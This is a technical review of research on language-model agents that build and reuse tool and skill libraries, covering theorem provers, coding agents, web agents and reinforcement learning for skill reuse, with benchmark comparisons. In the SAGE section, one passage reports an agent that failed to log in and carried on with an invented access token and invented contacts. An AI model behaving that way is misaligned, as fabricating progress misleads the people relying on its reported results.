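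Equal spending can mean several things, though. Sesterhenn and colleagues counted calls, which ignores differences in prompt length. Price accounts for the length of prompts and answers, but it changes with the provider's rates. The comparison also depends on whether spending on learning counts as part of the test. LEGO-Prover's evolver ran entirely during the test, so the spending on more than 20,000 lemmas was divided among 244 problems. Spending per problem would be lower if the library had already been built and a thousand later problems could draw on it. This would help LEGO-Prover only if later problems used the lemmas, and the reuse counts suggest that they wouldn't.

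### Is there anything to reuse?

A system can reuse a function only if more than one problem needs it. After reading through MATH, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that its questions are too diverse, and that Python's standard libraries already cover what the questions have in common. They say their results don't show whether TroVE or LEGO-Prover could learn a library from more suitable problems. They propose building a test set around a known library, so that testers know which functions are worth storing.

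Their evidence is also uneven. The finding on TroVE is solid for what it covers, with five runs on 3,201 questions, but CodeLlama-7B solved only about a quarter of them. The experiment with separate databases had only 12 problems and two runs, so a single problem changes a run's score by about eight points. The models are also old, and a stronger model might write more general functions, although it would also need them less.

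Toolboxes may also help people check programs faster and more accurately. Wang, Neubig and Fried asked six people to judge whether programs that answered questions about tables were correct. They took 17.5 seconds per program and judged 87% correctly when the programs used TroVE's functions, compared with 25.5 seconds and 77% for plain Python. Programs with functions written for a single question took longest to check, at 30.7 seconds. A compute-matched baseline doesn't affect this result, though the study used only 100 questions.

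Later work has begun to report reuse directly. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Tools*, built a system that writes Python functions while it solves problems in physics, chemistry, mathematics and materials science, where many problems share formulas. It splits each new function into smaller ones to make them easier to reuse. Their "tool reuse rate" is

TRR@k = (number of tools with at least k uses) / (number of tools)

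The measure is not very informative at k = 1, because a function used only on the problem that prompted it may count. Higher values of k are more informative. The benchmark released with the system has 925 tools for 1,590 problems, or fewer than two problems per tool, although a problem can use several tools. The system wrote those tools itself, so the benchmark may suit it better than other systems.

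The strongest case for a reusable library of lemmas comes from *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for Lean, another proof checker. Si, one of the critics and a co-author of both papers with Berlot-Attwell, also worked on it. DreamProver learns from about 100 training theorems in each area of mathematics. Like DreamCoder, it alternates between solving problems and compressing what it found. It groups similar intermediate results, uses a model to write a more general lemma that covers each group, and deletes the least-used lemmas when the library is full. The library stays below 100 lemmas, so all of it fits in the prompt.

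The lemmas come from training theorems, so any that appears in the proof of a test theorem counts as reused. On six test sets with 303 theorems in total, DreamProver with Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 181. Hilbert, an agent that breaks theorems into subgoals and keeps no library between them, proved 136 with the same model. Zhang and colleagues report that DreamProver used 48% fewer tokens than earlier methods, so its lead doesn't come from more attempts during the test. But the two agents differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the library's effect. The lemmas are mostly well-known theorems in a clean form, so part of the benefit may be that they prompt the model to use the right results.

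DreamProver saves tokens overall only if it saves more on test theorems than it uses in learning. Suppose it uses as many tokens on each training theorem as Hilbert uses on a test theorem, and goes through the 100 training theorems once. At a saving of 48% per test theorem, it would need about 208 theorems in the same area to make up for the tokens used in training. The largest area in the test, inequalities, had 154. DreamProver goes through its training theorems more than once, which raises the number needed. But it also proves theorems that Hilbert can't, and this estimate leaves out that benefit.

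## DynaSaur and Live-SWE-agent: writing a tool when one is missing

LEGO-Prover almost never reused its lemmas, but an agent can also write a tool because its current task needs one. This is easiest when the agent acts by running code, since it can call a function as soon as it has written it. For such an agent, a new function mainly saves work or prevents mistakes.

The function may help within the task that prompted it, where the agent might call it ten times, or on later tasks if the harness keeps it. DynaSaur's experiments separate these two benefits. Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each task, and the main results of SkillCraft, a skill-reuse benchmark, also seem to come from reuse within a single task.

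### DynaSaur: writing and accumulating functions

*DynaSaur* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that acts by writing Python. At each step the model writes a thought and a piece of code, which can define a new function, call an existing one, or do both. An interpreter runs the code, and the output or error message becomes the next observation. The agent starts with some tools written by people, such as tools for searching the web and reading files.

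The harness stores the agent's functions with their descriptions. To find one, the agent calls a search action with a text query and gets back the functions whose descriptions are most similar to the query. In Voyager, the harness ran this search automatically.

The main test was GAIA, a set of questions that have short answers but often require several steps of searching, reading files and calculating. One question comes with a map drawn in an Excel sheet, where the colours of the cells matter. A tool that converts files to text loses the colours, but an agent that can write its own function can read them from the file.

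The ablation adds one ability at a time. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 165, the size of GAIA's public validation set.

| Version | Correct | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tools written by people | 35.15% | 58 |
| The same, plus writing new functions | 38.79% | 64 |
| The same, plus a library of accumulated functions | 41.82% | 69 |

Writing functions for the current question added six correct answers, and keeping functions from earlier questions added five more. The scores are out of date because far stronger models have appeared since 2024. The split between the two gains is still informative, but the numbers are small. Even if the agent with the library still solved every question it could solve without it, a gain of five would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

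The library was frozen during the test, so the third row measures transfer to new questions. The agent still wrote 94 new functions on the test questions, which suggests the stored ones left many gaps.

### Live-SWE-agent: a shell and a reminder

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to repairing software in *Live-SWE-agent*. They started from mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines in which the model's only action is to run a shell command, and changed almost nothing except the prompts. In the first prompt, they explain how to write a Python script and run it as a tool, and they tell the agent to make at least a simple tool for editing files. After nearly every command, the agent gets a reminder to review its work and consider whether another tool would help.

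The prompt also says that a tool need not be general. LATM and Voyager required general functions because those functions had to work on later problems. *Live-SWE-agent* mentions saving useful tools for later tasks only as future work, and *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) describes such tools as ephemeral.

The editing tool shows what the shell lacks. Suppose the agent wants to change a timeout from 30 to 60 seconds and runs

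`sed -i 's/timeout = 30/timeout = 60/' config.py`

If the file has `timeout=30`, without spaces, the command finds nothing to replace and leaves the file unchanged. It prints no warning and returns a success code. The harness passes that code to the model, which may go on to test a repair it never made. The tool the agent wrote replaces, inserts or deletes text at given lines, and prints a warning if the old text isn't there. An agent could instead check the file after every `sed` command, but it would have to remember to do so.

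Other tools were specific to one problem. For a library catalogue program, the agent wrote a script that prints binary files in MARC, a format for bibliographic records, as readable text. The agent could then inspect the files used as test cases.

### Scores on SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. People checked that each description contains enough information to solve the problem. The table gives the share of problems solved with one attempt each, and the average cost.

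| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

The gains are 16 to 24 problems out of 500. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about 3 percentage points, or 15 problems, so no single model's gain is conclusive, but all four models improved. Xia and colleagues took the baseline scores from published results where they could, so differences in how the two sets of runs were done may account for some of the gains.

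SWE-bench Pro has 731 harder public problems in four programming languages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of them at $0.73 per problem. The baseline, SWE-agent, solved 43.6% with the same model, using viewing and editing tools written by people rather than by the agent. The 2.2-point gap could be due to chance, but it is a good result that Live-SWE-agent, with a few paragraphs of instructions, matched SWE-agent's harness of nearly 7,000 lines.

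Xia and colleagues also compared Live-SWE-agent with three agents that improve their own code in advance and keep the changes. Live-SWE-agent solved 39 of 60 problems, and the best of the other three solved 34 after 512 hours of preparation.

### Is it the tools or the reminder?

An ablation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 problems gives a more puzzling result.

| Version | Solved | Tools per problem |
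|---|---|---|
| Shell only | 62% | 0 |
| Instructions for making tools | 64% | 2.92 |
| The same, plus the repeated reminder | 76% | 3.28 |

With the instructions, the agent wrote almost three tools per problem and solved one more problem out of 50. The reminder added only about a third of a tool per problem, but the agent solved six more. Xia and colleagues believe the reminder leads to tools better suited to the problem. But it also prompts the agent to reflect on what it has done so far, which could help without any tool. Testing a reminder to reflect that doesn't mention tools would separate the two explanations, but the ablation doesn't include this test.

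The 14-point gain in this subset also shrinks to 4.8 points for the same model on all 500 problems.

On the same 50 problems, the weakest model, GPT-5-Nano, fell from 22 solved to 7 when it could make tools, because it didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. GPT-5-Mini lost one problem, GPT-5 gained four and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained seven. Xia and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more. The full test set only partly supports this, since GPT-5-Mini gained 3.2 points there, as much as Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the four models. A model apparently needs some minimum ability to benefit from making tools, but above that minimum, stronger models don't clearly benefit more.

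The plain shell has remained a standard way of testing models. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, GPT-5.5 used mini-SWE-agent to solve 70% of the problems in the DeepSWE benchmark. Solutions to these problems need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro.

### SkillCraft: saving combinations of tools

*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of tasks designed to be so repetitive that saving a procedure should help. It has 21 families of tasks, such as compiling a cocktail menu or analysing software repositories, with six versions of each. An easy task covers three items with three tool calls each (nine calls), while a hard one covers five items with five calls each (25 calls). A task counts as solved if the output scores at least 90% under a hand-written rule.

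In the baseline, the agent calls the supplied tools one at a time. In skill mode, it can also save a Python script that combines several calls, list the saved scripts, read them and run them with new inputs. The harness rejects scripts with syntax errors and flags those that mostly return empty or unknown values. For the cocktail menu, Claude Sonnet 4.5 saved one script that makes all five calls for a drink, then ran it for the margarita, the mojito and three other drinks.

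The table gives results for six of the eight models on all 126 tasks. The token savings are averages over the tasks that the model solved in both modes.

| Model | Solved without skills | Solved with skills | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 119 | 121 | −71% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 117 | 119 | −11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 109 | 114 | −79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 108 | 116 | −54% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91 | 108 | −39% |
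| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 55 | 56 | −42% |

For strong models, the benefit is mainly lower cost. GPT-5.2's average cost per task fell from $1.77 to $0.43. In the baseline, every tool's full output goes into the prompt and stays there for the remaining steps. A script passes one tool's output straight to the next and returns only the fields the task needs. The saving depends partly on how many tokens a model used in the baseline. MiniMax-M2.1 saved little because it already used few.

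Weaker models would have done better without some of the skills they made. DeepSeek-V3.2 saved a script for a nine-call task about cat breeds, but the script left out two required fields, and repairing the output took eight more calls. DeepSeek used 1.5 million tokens, while Claude made the nine calls directly and used half as many tokens.

When Chen and colleagues also let skills call other skills, as Voyager's functions do, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79% and its token use more than doubled compared with skills that call only the supplied tools. In one failure, a low-level script returned an empty field for a rare dog breed. The script that called it crashed while trying to split that field into words, which then crashed the script compiling the whole encyclopedia. Nested skills still ran without an error at least 95% of the time, so running without an error is weak evidence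 that the task will succeed.

### Kept within a task or across tasks

SkillCraft's main results appear to measure reuse within a task. The harness keeps saved scripts in each task's own workspace, and a separate experiment had to copy them between tasks. The number of runs per script also fits this reading, at 2.3 to 3.0 on easy tasks, which have three items, and 3.0 to 4.9 on hard tasks, which have five.

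| Experiment | Where the agent wrote the tool | Where it used the tool |
|---|---|---|
| DynaSaur, new functions | The current question | The same question |
| DynaSaur, library | Earlier questions | New questions |
| Live-SWE-agent | The current software problem | The same problem |
| SkillCraft, main results | The current task | Other items in the same task |
| SkillCraft, easy to hard | Easy tasks in a family | The hard task in that family |
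| SkillCraft, hard to hard | A hard task | Apparently the same hard task |

In the copying experiment, agents could run the scripts they had been given but not write new ones. With scripts from easy tasks, Gemini 3 Pro solved 19 of the 21 hard tasks, up from 16 without them, and used 41% fewer tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 20 to 21 and used 19% fewer tokens. The hard tasks have new items with more steps each, but they belong to the same family and use the same tools, so this is close to testing on a new instance.

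Gemini solved all 21 hard tasks using scripts from hard tasks. Chen and colleagues say in one account that the scripts came from different hard tasks in the same family, and in another that they came from the same tasks. Each family has only one hard task, so the second account must be right. The perfect score therefore shows that the agent could repeat a task it had already done.

### Why not write the tool again?

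A capable model can write a script for a cocktail menu in a few seconds, so it arguably has no need to store one. Storing a tool also takes work, because the agent has to make the code general, describe it, find it later and judge whether it fits. If a script is quick to rewrite, each reuse saves little, so it may take many reuses to make up for that work.

SkillCraft tests this objection directly. On 48 tasks, Chen and colleagues let the agent write throwaway scripts with all the values filled in.

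| Model and method | Solved, of 48 | Tokens per task | Script runs without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, separate tool calls | 47 | 1.72M | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, saved skills | 43 | 0.34M | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, throwaway scripts | 46 | 0.16M | 68% |
| GPT-5.2, separate tool calls | 45 | 1.18M | – |
| GPT-5.2, saved skills | 43 | 0.26M | 97% |
| GPT-5.2, throwaway scripts | 41 | 0.06M | 68% |

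Throwaway scripts used less than half as many tokens as saved skills with Claude and less than a quarter as many with GPT-5.2. The scripts failed far more often when run, but this had no consistent effect on the number of tasks solved. Claude solved three more tasks with scripts than with saved skills, and GPT-5.2 solved two fewer. Most of the token saving that *SkillCraft* reports therefore seems to come from letting the agent write code at all.

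Claude also used no fewer tokens when it was given finished skills than when it wrote its own. On hard tasks, it used 0.44 million tokens when it wrote skills during the task and 0.47 million when it started with skills from an earlier run of the same task. When it had only skills from easy tasks, it used 1.56 million, probably because those scripts covered only some of the calls and it wasn't allowed to write better ones. These figures come from different experiments on nearly the same tasks, so small differences mean little, but a gap of more than a million tokens is probably too large to be explained by differences between the experiments.

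Studies of newer models found similar results. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared agents that had only a shell with agents that could also make and keep tools, on office tasks. It found no detectable gain in score on tasks where agents used their own tools. Calls to reused tools succeeded about as often as freshly written code with Claude Opus 4.8, and less often with GPT-5.5. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping earlier context and feedback did about as well on average as maintaining a skill library.

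Agents left to themselves also don't reuse many of the scripts they write. In *CUAWright* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 776 executable files while solving computer tasks from the OSWorld 2 benchmark, but ran only 192 of them (24.7%) in more than one command.

The objection is weaker when the model using a tool could not have written it reliably. On eight hard SkillCraft tasks, four models solved every task with skills written by Claude, using 54% to 81% fewer tokens than without skills. Skills written by MiniMax were much worse, with token use ranging from 18% lower to 48% higher than without skills. In LATM, GPT-3.5 similarly benefited from functions written by GPT-4.

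Rewriting a tool can also take several attempts. *El Agente Forjador* (2026), a system that writes tools for quantum simulations, had to create new tools in 29.9% of its working rounds with Kimi K2.5 and edit existing ones in 13.9%. The paper attributes such repairs to weaker models, although Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same rates. Reusing a stored tool that has already been repaired saves the repair work as well as the time needed to write the code.

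Some tools also include saved results that a model could not recover just by rewriting the code. *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (2026) describes agents that answer questions over large collections of files. Their tools can include a saved index or summary of those files. A model could rewrite the indexing program quickly, but it would still have to read all the files again to rebuild the index.

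## Agent Skill Induction and SkillWeaver: actions learned on websites

A model can't work out from general knowledge that a particular shop keeps its customer reviews under the "Marketing" menu. It has to find that out on the site, and a stored function can save it from having to search again. The case for storing tools is weaker for short scripts, which a capable model can rewrite whenever it needs them. Website tasks also often share steps. For example, many tasks on a shopping site start with a product search.

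A web agent's base actions are roughly those of a person using a browser. The agent in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) has 15, including clicking an element, typing into it, scrolling, choosing from a menu and switching tabs. It reads the page as an accessibility tree, a text outline in which each button, link or text box has a number, so `click(478)` clicks element 478. Searching for a product takes three base actions: clicking the search box, typing the query and pressing Enter. The learned action `search_product(search_box_id, query)` does all three in one call.

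### WebArena and routines stored as text

Most of this work uses WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites that researchers host themselves. The sites are an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, a GitLab server for software projects and a map. Some tasks involve more than one site. A program checks whether the agent completed each task.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (AWM; Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stores repeated procedures as text. A model extracts common routines from past runs, either on training examples or on the test tasks as they come, and the harness puts relevant ones in the prompt. The agent still carries out every step with base actions. AWM raised the baseline success rate by a relative 51.1% on WebArena and 24.6% on Mind2Web, a benchmark covering 137 real websites.

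Text routines can be hard to reuse. In examples that Wang, Gandhi and colleagues collected from the shop, one routine combines searching for a product with adding it to a wish list, so it fits poorly when the user wants the product in the cart. Three routines also give the search box different numbers (621, 565 and 473). These numbers are specific to the pages where the runs took place, so an agent that copied one could type into the wrong element.

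### Agent Skill Induction: rerun the task before storing the function

Agent Skill Induction (ASI), the system in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, stores routines as Python functions and adds them to the agent's action set. It learns while working through the test tasks, without access to their correct answers. All of its components use Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

1. The agent attempts a task with its base actions and any functions it has already learned.
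2. The model judges whether the attempt succeeded. ASI learns nothing from attempts that the model judges to have failed.
3. The harness removes steps that caused errors, and the model shortens the agent's reasoning to one sentence per step.
4. The model writes one or more functions of two to five steps each and rewrites the run so that it calls them.
5. The harness cuts off any base actions after the last function call. It runs what remains on the website, and the agent finishes the task from there.
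6. The library keeps the functions that the agent called if the model judges the new run successful, the run used at least one new function, and every function call changed the page.

The cut in step 5 prevents a false pass. In one task, for example, the agent must count the reviews that mention the word "satisfied". The original run ends with the agent sending the correct answer, "2", to the user. If the rewritten run included that step, it would give the right answer even if the new functions did nothing.

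Because the rerun uses the same task, it catches functions that don't work but not functions that are too narrow. For the reviews task, the model wrote `open_marketing_reviews()`, which clicks two links with fixed names, and `search_reviews()`, which accepts any search term. Both can pass, but the second is useful more often. The same model also judges both runs, so it could make the same mistake twice. The test is still stricter than AWM's procedure, which has no rerun. On the shopping tasks, ASI's functions passed 15.6% of the time, while AWM added new routines 31.4% of the time.

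The table gives results on WebArena, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Agent | Success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Base actions only | 32.7% | 5.6 |
| AWM (text) | 36.3% | 5.9 |
| ASI (code) | 40.4% | 5.0 |

ASI completed about 63 more tasks than the agent with fixed actions and about 33 more than AWM. These leads are 7.7 and 4.1 percentage points, which the paper reports as relative gains of 23.5% and 11.3%. If the runs were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about 2.4 points, so the lead over fixed actions is fairly secure, but the lead over AWM is less certain. ASI also took slightly fewer steps, but a function call counts as one step however many clicks it makes.

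Functions helped much more on longer tasks that Wang, Gandhi and colleagues wrote themselves, such as adding five products to a cart. They scored each agent by the share of checkpoints it reached. The average score across the five sites was 41% with base actions, 59% with AWM and 80% with ASI, and the average number of steps was 24.5, 20.6 and 15.0 respectively. One task was to update a customer's billing and shipping addresses after a move. The agent with base actions reached its 50-step limit without finishing, while AWM took 27 steps and ASI took four. The tasks were designed to repeat the same procedures, so the results show how many steps functions can save in favourable conditions rather than on typical requests.

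### SkillWeaver: practising on a site before any task arrives

ASI learns from users' tasks, while *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) has the agent explore a site beforehand and set its own exercises. GPT-4o looks at the page and the current library and proposes a short new skill. This may be a procedure such as filling in a form, a route to part of the site, or a way to extract data such as a full list of reviews. The agent practises the skill until a model judges an attempt successful, and GPT-4o turns that attempt into a Python function. The harness then tests the function, using inputs the model invents if any are needed, and the model debugs the function if it fails. The agent gets 160 iterations per site, and in each one it either practises a skill or tests one.

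When a user gives the agent a task, another model call picks out relevant functions and drops those whose preconditions don't hold. Using these functions raised GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena from 22.6% to 29.8%.

The live test covered 57 tasks on four public websites, and people judged the results. With the functions, the success rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, which works out to an increase from 23 tasks to 32. Five of the nine additional successes were on one site, Drugs.com. The success rate didn't change on a car site. The functions brought the agent to the right final page in four of the nine tasks there, but it failed at the last steps, which required interpreting the page.

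Zheng and colleagues also gave GPT-4o's functions to GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, whose success rate rose from 9.2% to 14.1%. GPT-4o gained more in absolute terms (7.2 points against 4.9), so the paper's claim that weaker agents benefit more is true only of relative gains. Even with the functions, GPT-4o-mini performed well below GPT-4o without them. Both models sometimes failed to choose a suitable function or gave it bad inputs. When asked for a cookie recipe without nuts, for example, the agent chose the right search function but entered "chocolate chip, -nuts", which returned no results.

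SkillWeaver's functions may not help a newer model at all. *WebXSkill* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested them with GPT-5 on 154 WebArena tasks. GPT-5 solved 59.7% without any skills and 37.4% with the original SkillWeaver agent, but the two scores may not come from the same tasks, because no whole number of tasks out of 154 gives 37.4%. When *WebXSkill* ran the functions in its own harness, GPT-5 again solved 59.7%. So the functions seem to have made no difference, and the lower score probably came from SkillWeaver's harness.

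GPT-5 could still benefit from skills. In the same harness, it solved 69.5% of the tasks with skills that Wang, Wu and colleagues had extracted from 2,500 practice runs. More than 60% of SkillWeaver's functions only retrieve data, and the agent used only 8.2% of them, so the library may have contained the wrong functions.

### Moving to another website

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues tested whether libraries learned on WebArena also help on real sites, using ten tasks each on Target, Reddit and Google Maps. The average success rate was 61% with base actions, 79% with AWM and 87% with ASI. The difference between AWM and ASI was not statistically significant, but ASI needed significantly fewer steps. `search_product` also worked on Target, but a function for sorting products did not, because it used a drop-down menu and Target has a sidebar. The agent usually recognised such incompatible functions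 and rarely tried them.

In *PolySkill*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to make functions less specific to one site by separating what a skill does from how each site does it, an idea borrowed from object-oriented programming. An abstract class for shopping sites lists skills such as searching and adding to the cart, without the code to perform them. A separate class for Amazon or Target contains the code for that site. A compound skill, such as finding a product, adding it to the cart and checking out, calls the skills by their abstract names, so the model writes it only once.

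When the agent reaches an unfamiliar shopping site, the abstract class specifies which skills to look for. The agent still has to learn how to perform them there. The compound skill carries over immediately in principle, but it can't run until the agent has code for each part that works on the new site.

In one experiment, Yu and colleagues let PolySkill agents explore a single shopping site, then tested them on that site and two others. Exploration raised the success rate by 4.9 to 22.2 percentage points on the explored site, but by only 0.6 to 2.9 points on the other two, where agents used less than 4% of the functions they had stored.

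Mind2Web allows a wider comparison. These are success rates in percent with GPT-4.1.

| Library | Familiar sites, new tasks | New sites | New kinds of site |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 56.2 | 62.3 |
| ASI, frozen | 52.3 | 54.9 | 57.3 |
| PolySkill, frozen | 55.4 | 57.6 | 60.1 |
| ASI, updated during the test | 59.4 | 58.7 | 62.1 |
| PolySkill, updated during the test | 63.2 | 61.3 | 63.4 |

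With a frozen library, PolySkill did slightly better than an agent with no library on familiar sites and on new sites of a familiar kind, but worse on new kinds of site. ASI with a frozen library did worse than no library in all three cases. Most of the benefit came from learning during the test.

Even that benefit is hard to interpret. Mind2Web has no program for checking results in this setting, so GPT-4.1 judged success, agreeing with human judgments 85% of the time. Its judgments also determined which runs the agent learned from. If it approved a flawed routine, the agent could store that routine, reuse it and get credit again.

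PolySkill's introduction reports that agents reused 31% of its skills on unseen websites, compared with less than 18% for earlier methods, but its conclusion reports that 73% transferred. The 31% figure is more credible because *Beyond Domains* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also reports 31.0% for PolySkill on new kinds of website when it can update its library.

SkillMigrator, a system by He and colleagues, goes further by separating skills from the kind of site as well. It stores general patterns, such as "fill in some labelled fields, then press the submit button", and an outline of the page where each pattern worked. It chooses a pattern for a new page by comparing both layout and words. A pattern learned by posting to a forum can then be used to fill in a product review in the shop's administration pages, with the post's title becoming the review's summary.

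On WebArena, SkillMigrator made fewer model calls per successful task than PolySkill (5.4 compared with 5.9), but it also solved fewer tasks (45.7% compared with 49.3%). Without the layout comparison, SkillMigrator solved 39.2%, barely more than the 38.5% solved by an agent without skills. On Mind2Web's new kinds of site, it scored 59.4% with its library frozen, again below the agent with no library. A skill that runs on an unfamiliar site therefore doesn't necessarily help the agent finish its task.

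### When a page changes

Live websites change often enough to disrupt research. Wang, Wu and colleagues excluded four of the 15 sites in the WebVoyager benchmark because site changes or CAPTCHAs had made the tasks on them invalid. Whether a learned action still works after a site changes depends largely on how it identifies the page elements it uses.

The agent reads the search box's number off the current page and passes it to ASI's `search_product`, so the function still works if the box moves, but not if the site needs an extra click before the box appears. SkillWeaver's functions instead contain fixed descriptions of page elements. One function, which identifies a pill on Drugs.com from its markings, failed during practice because several buttons matched the name "Search". The model repaired it by specifying the button's exact attributes, including the class names in the site's code,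 so a change to those names would now break the function even if the button looked the same.

*WebXSkill* and *SCAFFOLD* (2026) guard against this in different ways. WebXSkill offers a function only if the elements it needs are on the page. In SCAFFOLD, a function can describe an element in ordinary words, and a vision-language model finds the matching element when the function runs. SCAFFOLD's functions also have conditions that a model can check before and after each run. A small redesign is then less likely to break a function, but each call again depends on a model reading the page correctly, something that storing code was supposed to avoid.

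If a function fails, the agent can go back to base actions and learn a replacement. When Wang, Gandhi and colleagues let ASI update its library on the three real sites, its success rate stayed the same and it needed slightly fewer steps. But updating can also lower success on sites learned earlier. Yu and colleagues had agents learn on WebArena's shop, then Amazon, then Target, and retested them on the first shop. ASI's success rate there had dropped noticeably, while PolySkill's was stable, possibly because PolySkill keeps each site's code in a separate class.

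### Code against text

Unlike AWM, ASI tests its routines before storing them and lets the agent call them. ASI's lead over AWM seems to favour code, but either difference could contribute to it. An ablation on the shopping tasks separates their effects. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 187.

| What the agent received | Success | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untested text in the prompt | 32.6% | 61 |
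| Tested code in the prompt, not callable | 36.4% | 68 |
| Tested routines, rewritten as text | 39.0% | 73 |
| Tested code as callable actions | 40.1% | 75 |

Testing the routines accounts for most of the gain. Agents solved only two more tasks when they could call the tested routines than when the routines were described in words. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues report that agents often tried to call code in the prompt even though they couldn't, which explains why the code did worse than text.

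Li notes that nobody can test a text lesson directly. The ablation also suggests that a model can get around this problem by writing a routine as code, testing it, and then translating it into text.

*WebXSkill* provides stronger evidence for testing. GPT-5's success rate fell from 69.5% to 55.2% when Wang, Wu and colleagues stored functions without running them first. This is below the 59.7% it reached with no skills.

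Each WebXSkill skill contains both code and written instructions for every step, so an agent can run or read the same skill. WebXSkill therefore offers the cleanest comparison of the two forms. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | Model | Read as text | Run as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, 154 tasks | GPT-5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 57.8 | 59.1 |
| | Qwen3.5-122B | 53.9 | 48.7 |
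| | Qwen3.5-9B | 49.4 | 44.2 |
| WebVoyager, 11 live sites | GPT-5 | 82.7 | 86.1 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 85.9 | 90.0 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9 | 71.9 |

The WebArena differences are at most eight tasks and could be chance. The 13-point difference for Qwen3.5-9B on WebVoyager is about 61 tasks out of 469, which is much less likely to be chance. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-122B recovered less reliably when a function went wrong partway through. A model following instructions can look for a button that has moved, whereas one that has called a function may be left on an unexpected page.

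The agents didn't choose the better form when given both. Qwen3.5-122B ran the code 96% of the time and solved 42.2% of the WebArena tasks, fewer than with either form alone.

Running skills as code saves steps. GPT-5 averaged 9.3 steps on WebArena when it ran the skills, 10.5 when it read them and 10.4 without any. But text carries over more easily to other sites. On WebVoyager, GPT-5 solved 71.9% of the tasks without skills and 85.1% with text instructions learned only on WebArena's sites. It solved 82.7% with instructions learned for the WebVoyager sites themselves, so knowledge of the particular site can't explain the gain. The instructions may have worked mainly as general advice on how to use a website.

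## SAGE and SkillRL: training the model to write and use skills

The web agents wrote and called functions because their prompts told them to. Training usually rewards a model for finishing the current task, so it doesn't favour functions that will help with later tasks. Prompting may not make up for this. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) told Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, to write functions and reuse them on similar tasks. It solved 30.7% of the tasks, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary ReAct prompt in earlier work. In one run the agent failed to log in to a phone app and carried on with an invented access token and contacts. It then began the next task with the functions from this failed attempt in its library.

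Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. The model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. SAGE, the method in the same paper (published at the ACL conference in July 2026), also rewards the model for functions that help on a later task.

### AppWorld

The tasks come from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps and more than 100 users. The apps, which include Spotify, Gmail and the payment app Venmo, offer 457 operations in total. An agent looks up the operations it needs in the documentation and writes Python code that calls them. A program then checks the final state of the apps.

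AppWorld's 750 tasks are grouped into 250 scenarios. The three tasks in each scenario have similar instructions but different users. In one scenario, the first task is to text all of the user's parents and siblings who don't have a Venmo account. In the next task, the agent has to do the same for siblings and roommates. This grouping makes reuse easy to test, but reuse within a scenario is tested only on new instances of one task type.

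The two test sets are Test-Normal, with 168 tasks, and Test-Challenge, with 417 tasks that require Amazon or Gmail, which no training task uses. "Task goal completion" is the share of tasks solved, and "scenario goal completion" is the share of scenarios in which the agent solved all three tasks.

### How SAGE rewards reuse

Before reinforcement learning, Wang, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,129 examples in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and used functions. Training then works on pairs of tasks:

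1. The harness picks two tasks from one scenario and empties the library.
2. The model works on the first task, usually by defining a function and calling it at once. The harness stores functions that run without an error.
3. The model works on the second task with these functions in its prompt.
4. The harness scores both tasks and repeats the whole process until it has eight attempts at the pair.
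5. Training strengthens the attempts that scored above the average of the eight and weakens the others.

Let r₁ and r₂ be the ordinary scores for the two tasks, from 0 to 1. The rewards are

R₁ = r₁ + [the model solved both tasks, and the second used a function from the first]

R₂ = r₂ + [the model solved the second task using a function from the first]

where each bracket is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose that four of eight attempts solve both tasks, two of them with reuse, and the other four score zero. The rewards for the first task are then 2, 2, 1, 1 and four zeros, with an average of 0.75. An attempt with reuse is 1.25 above the average and one without reuse is 0.25 above it, so training strengthens the first five times as much. With r₁ alone, both would be 0.5 above the average.

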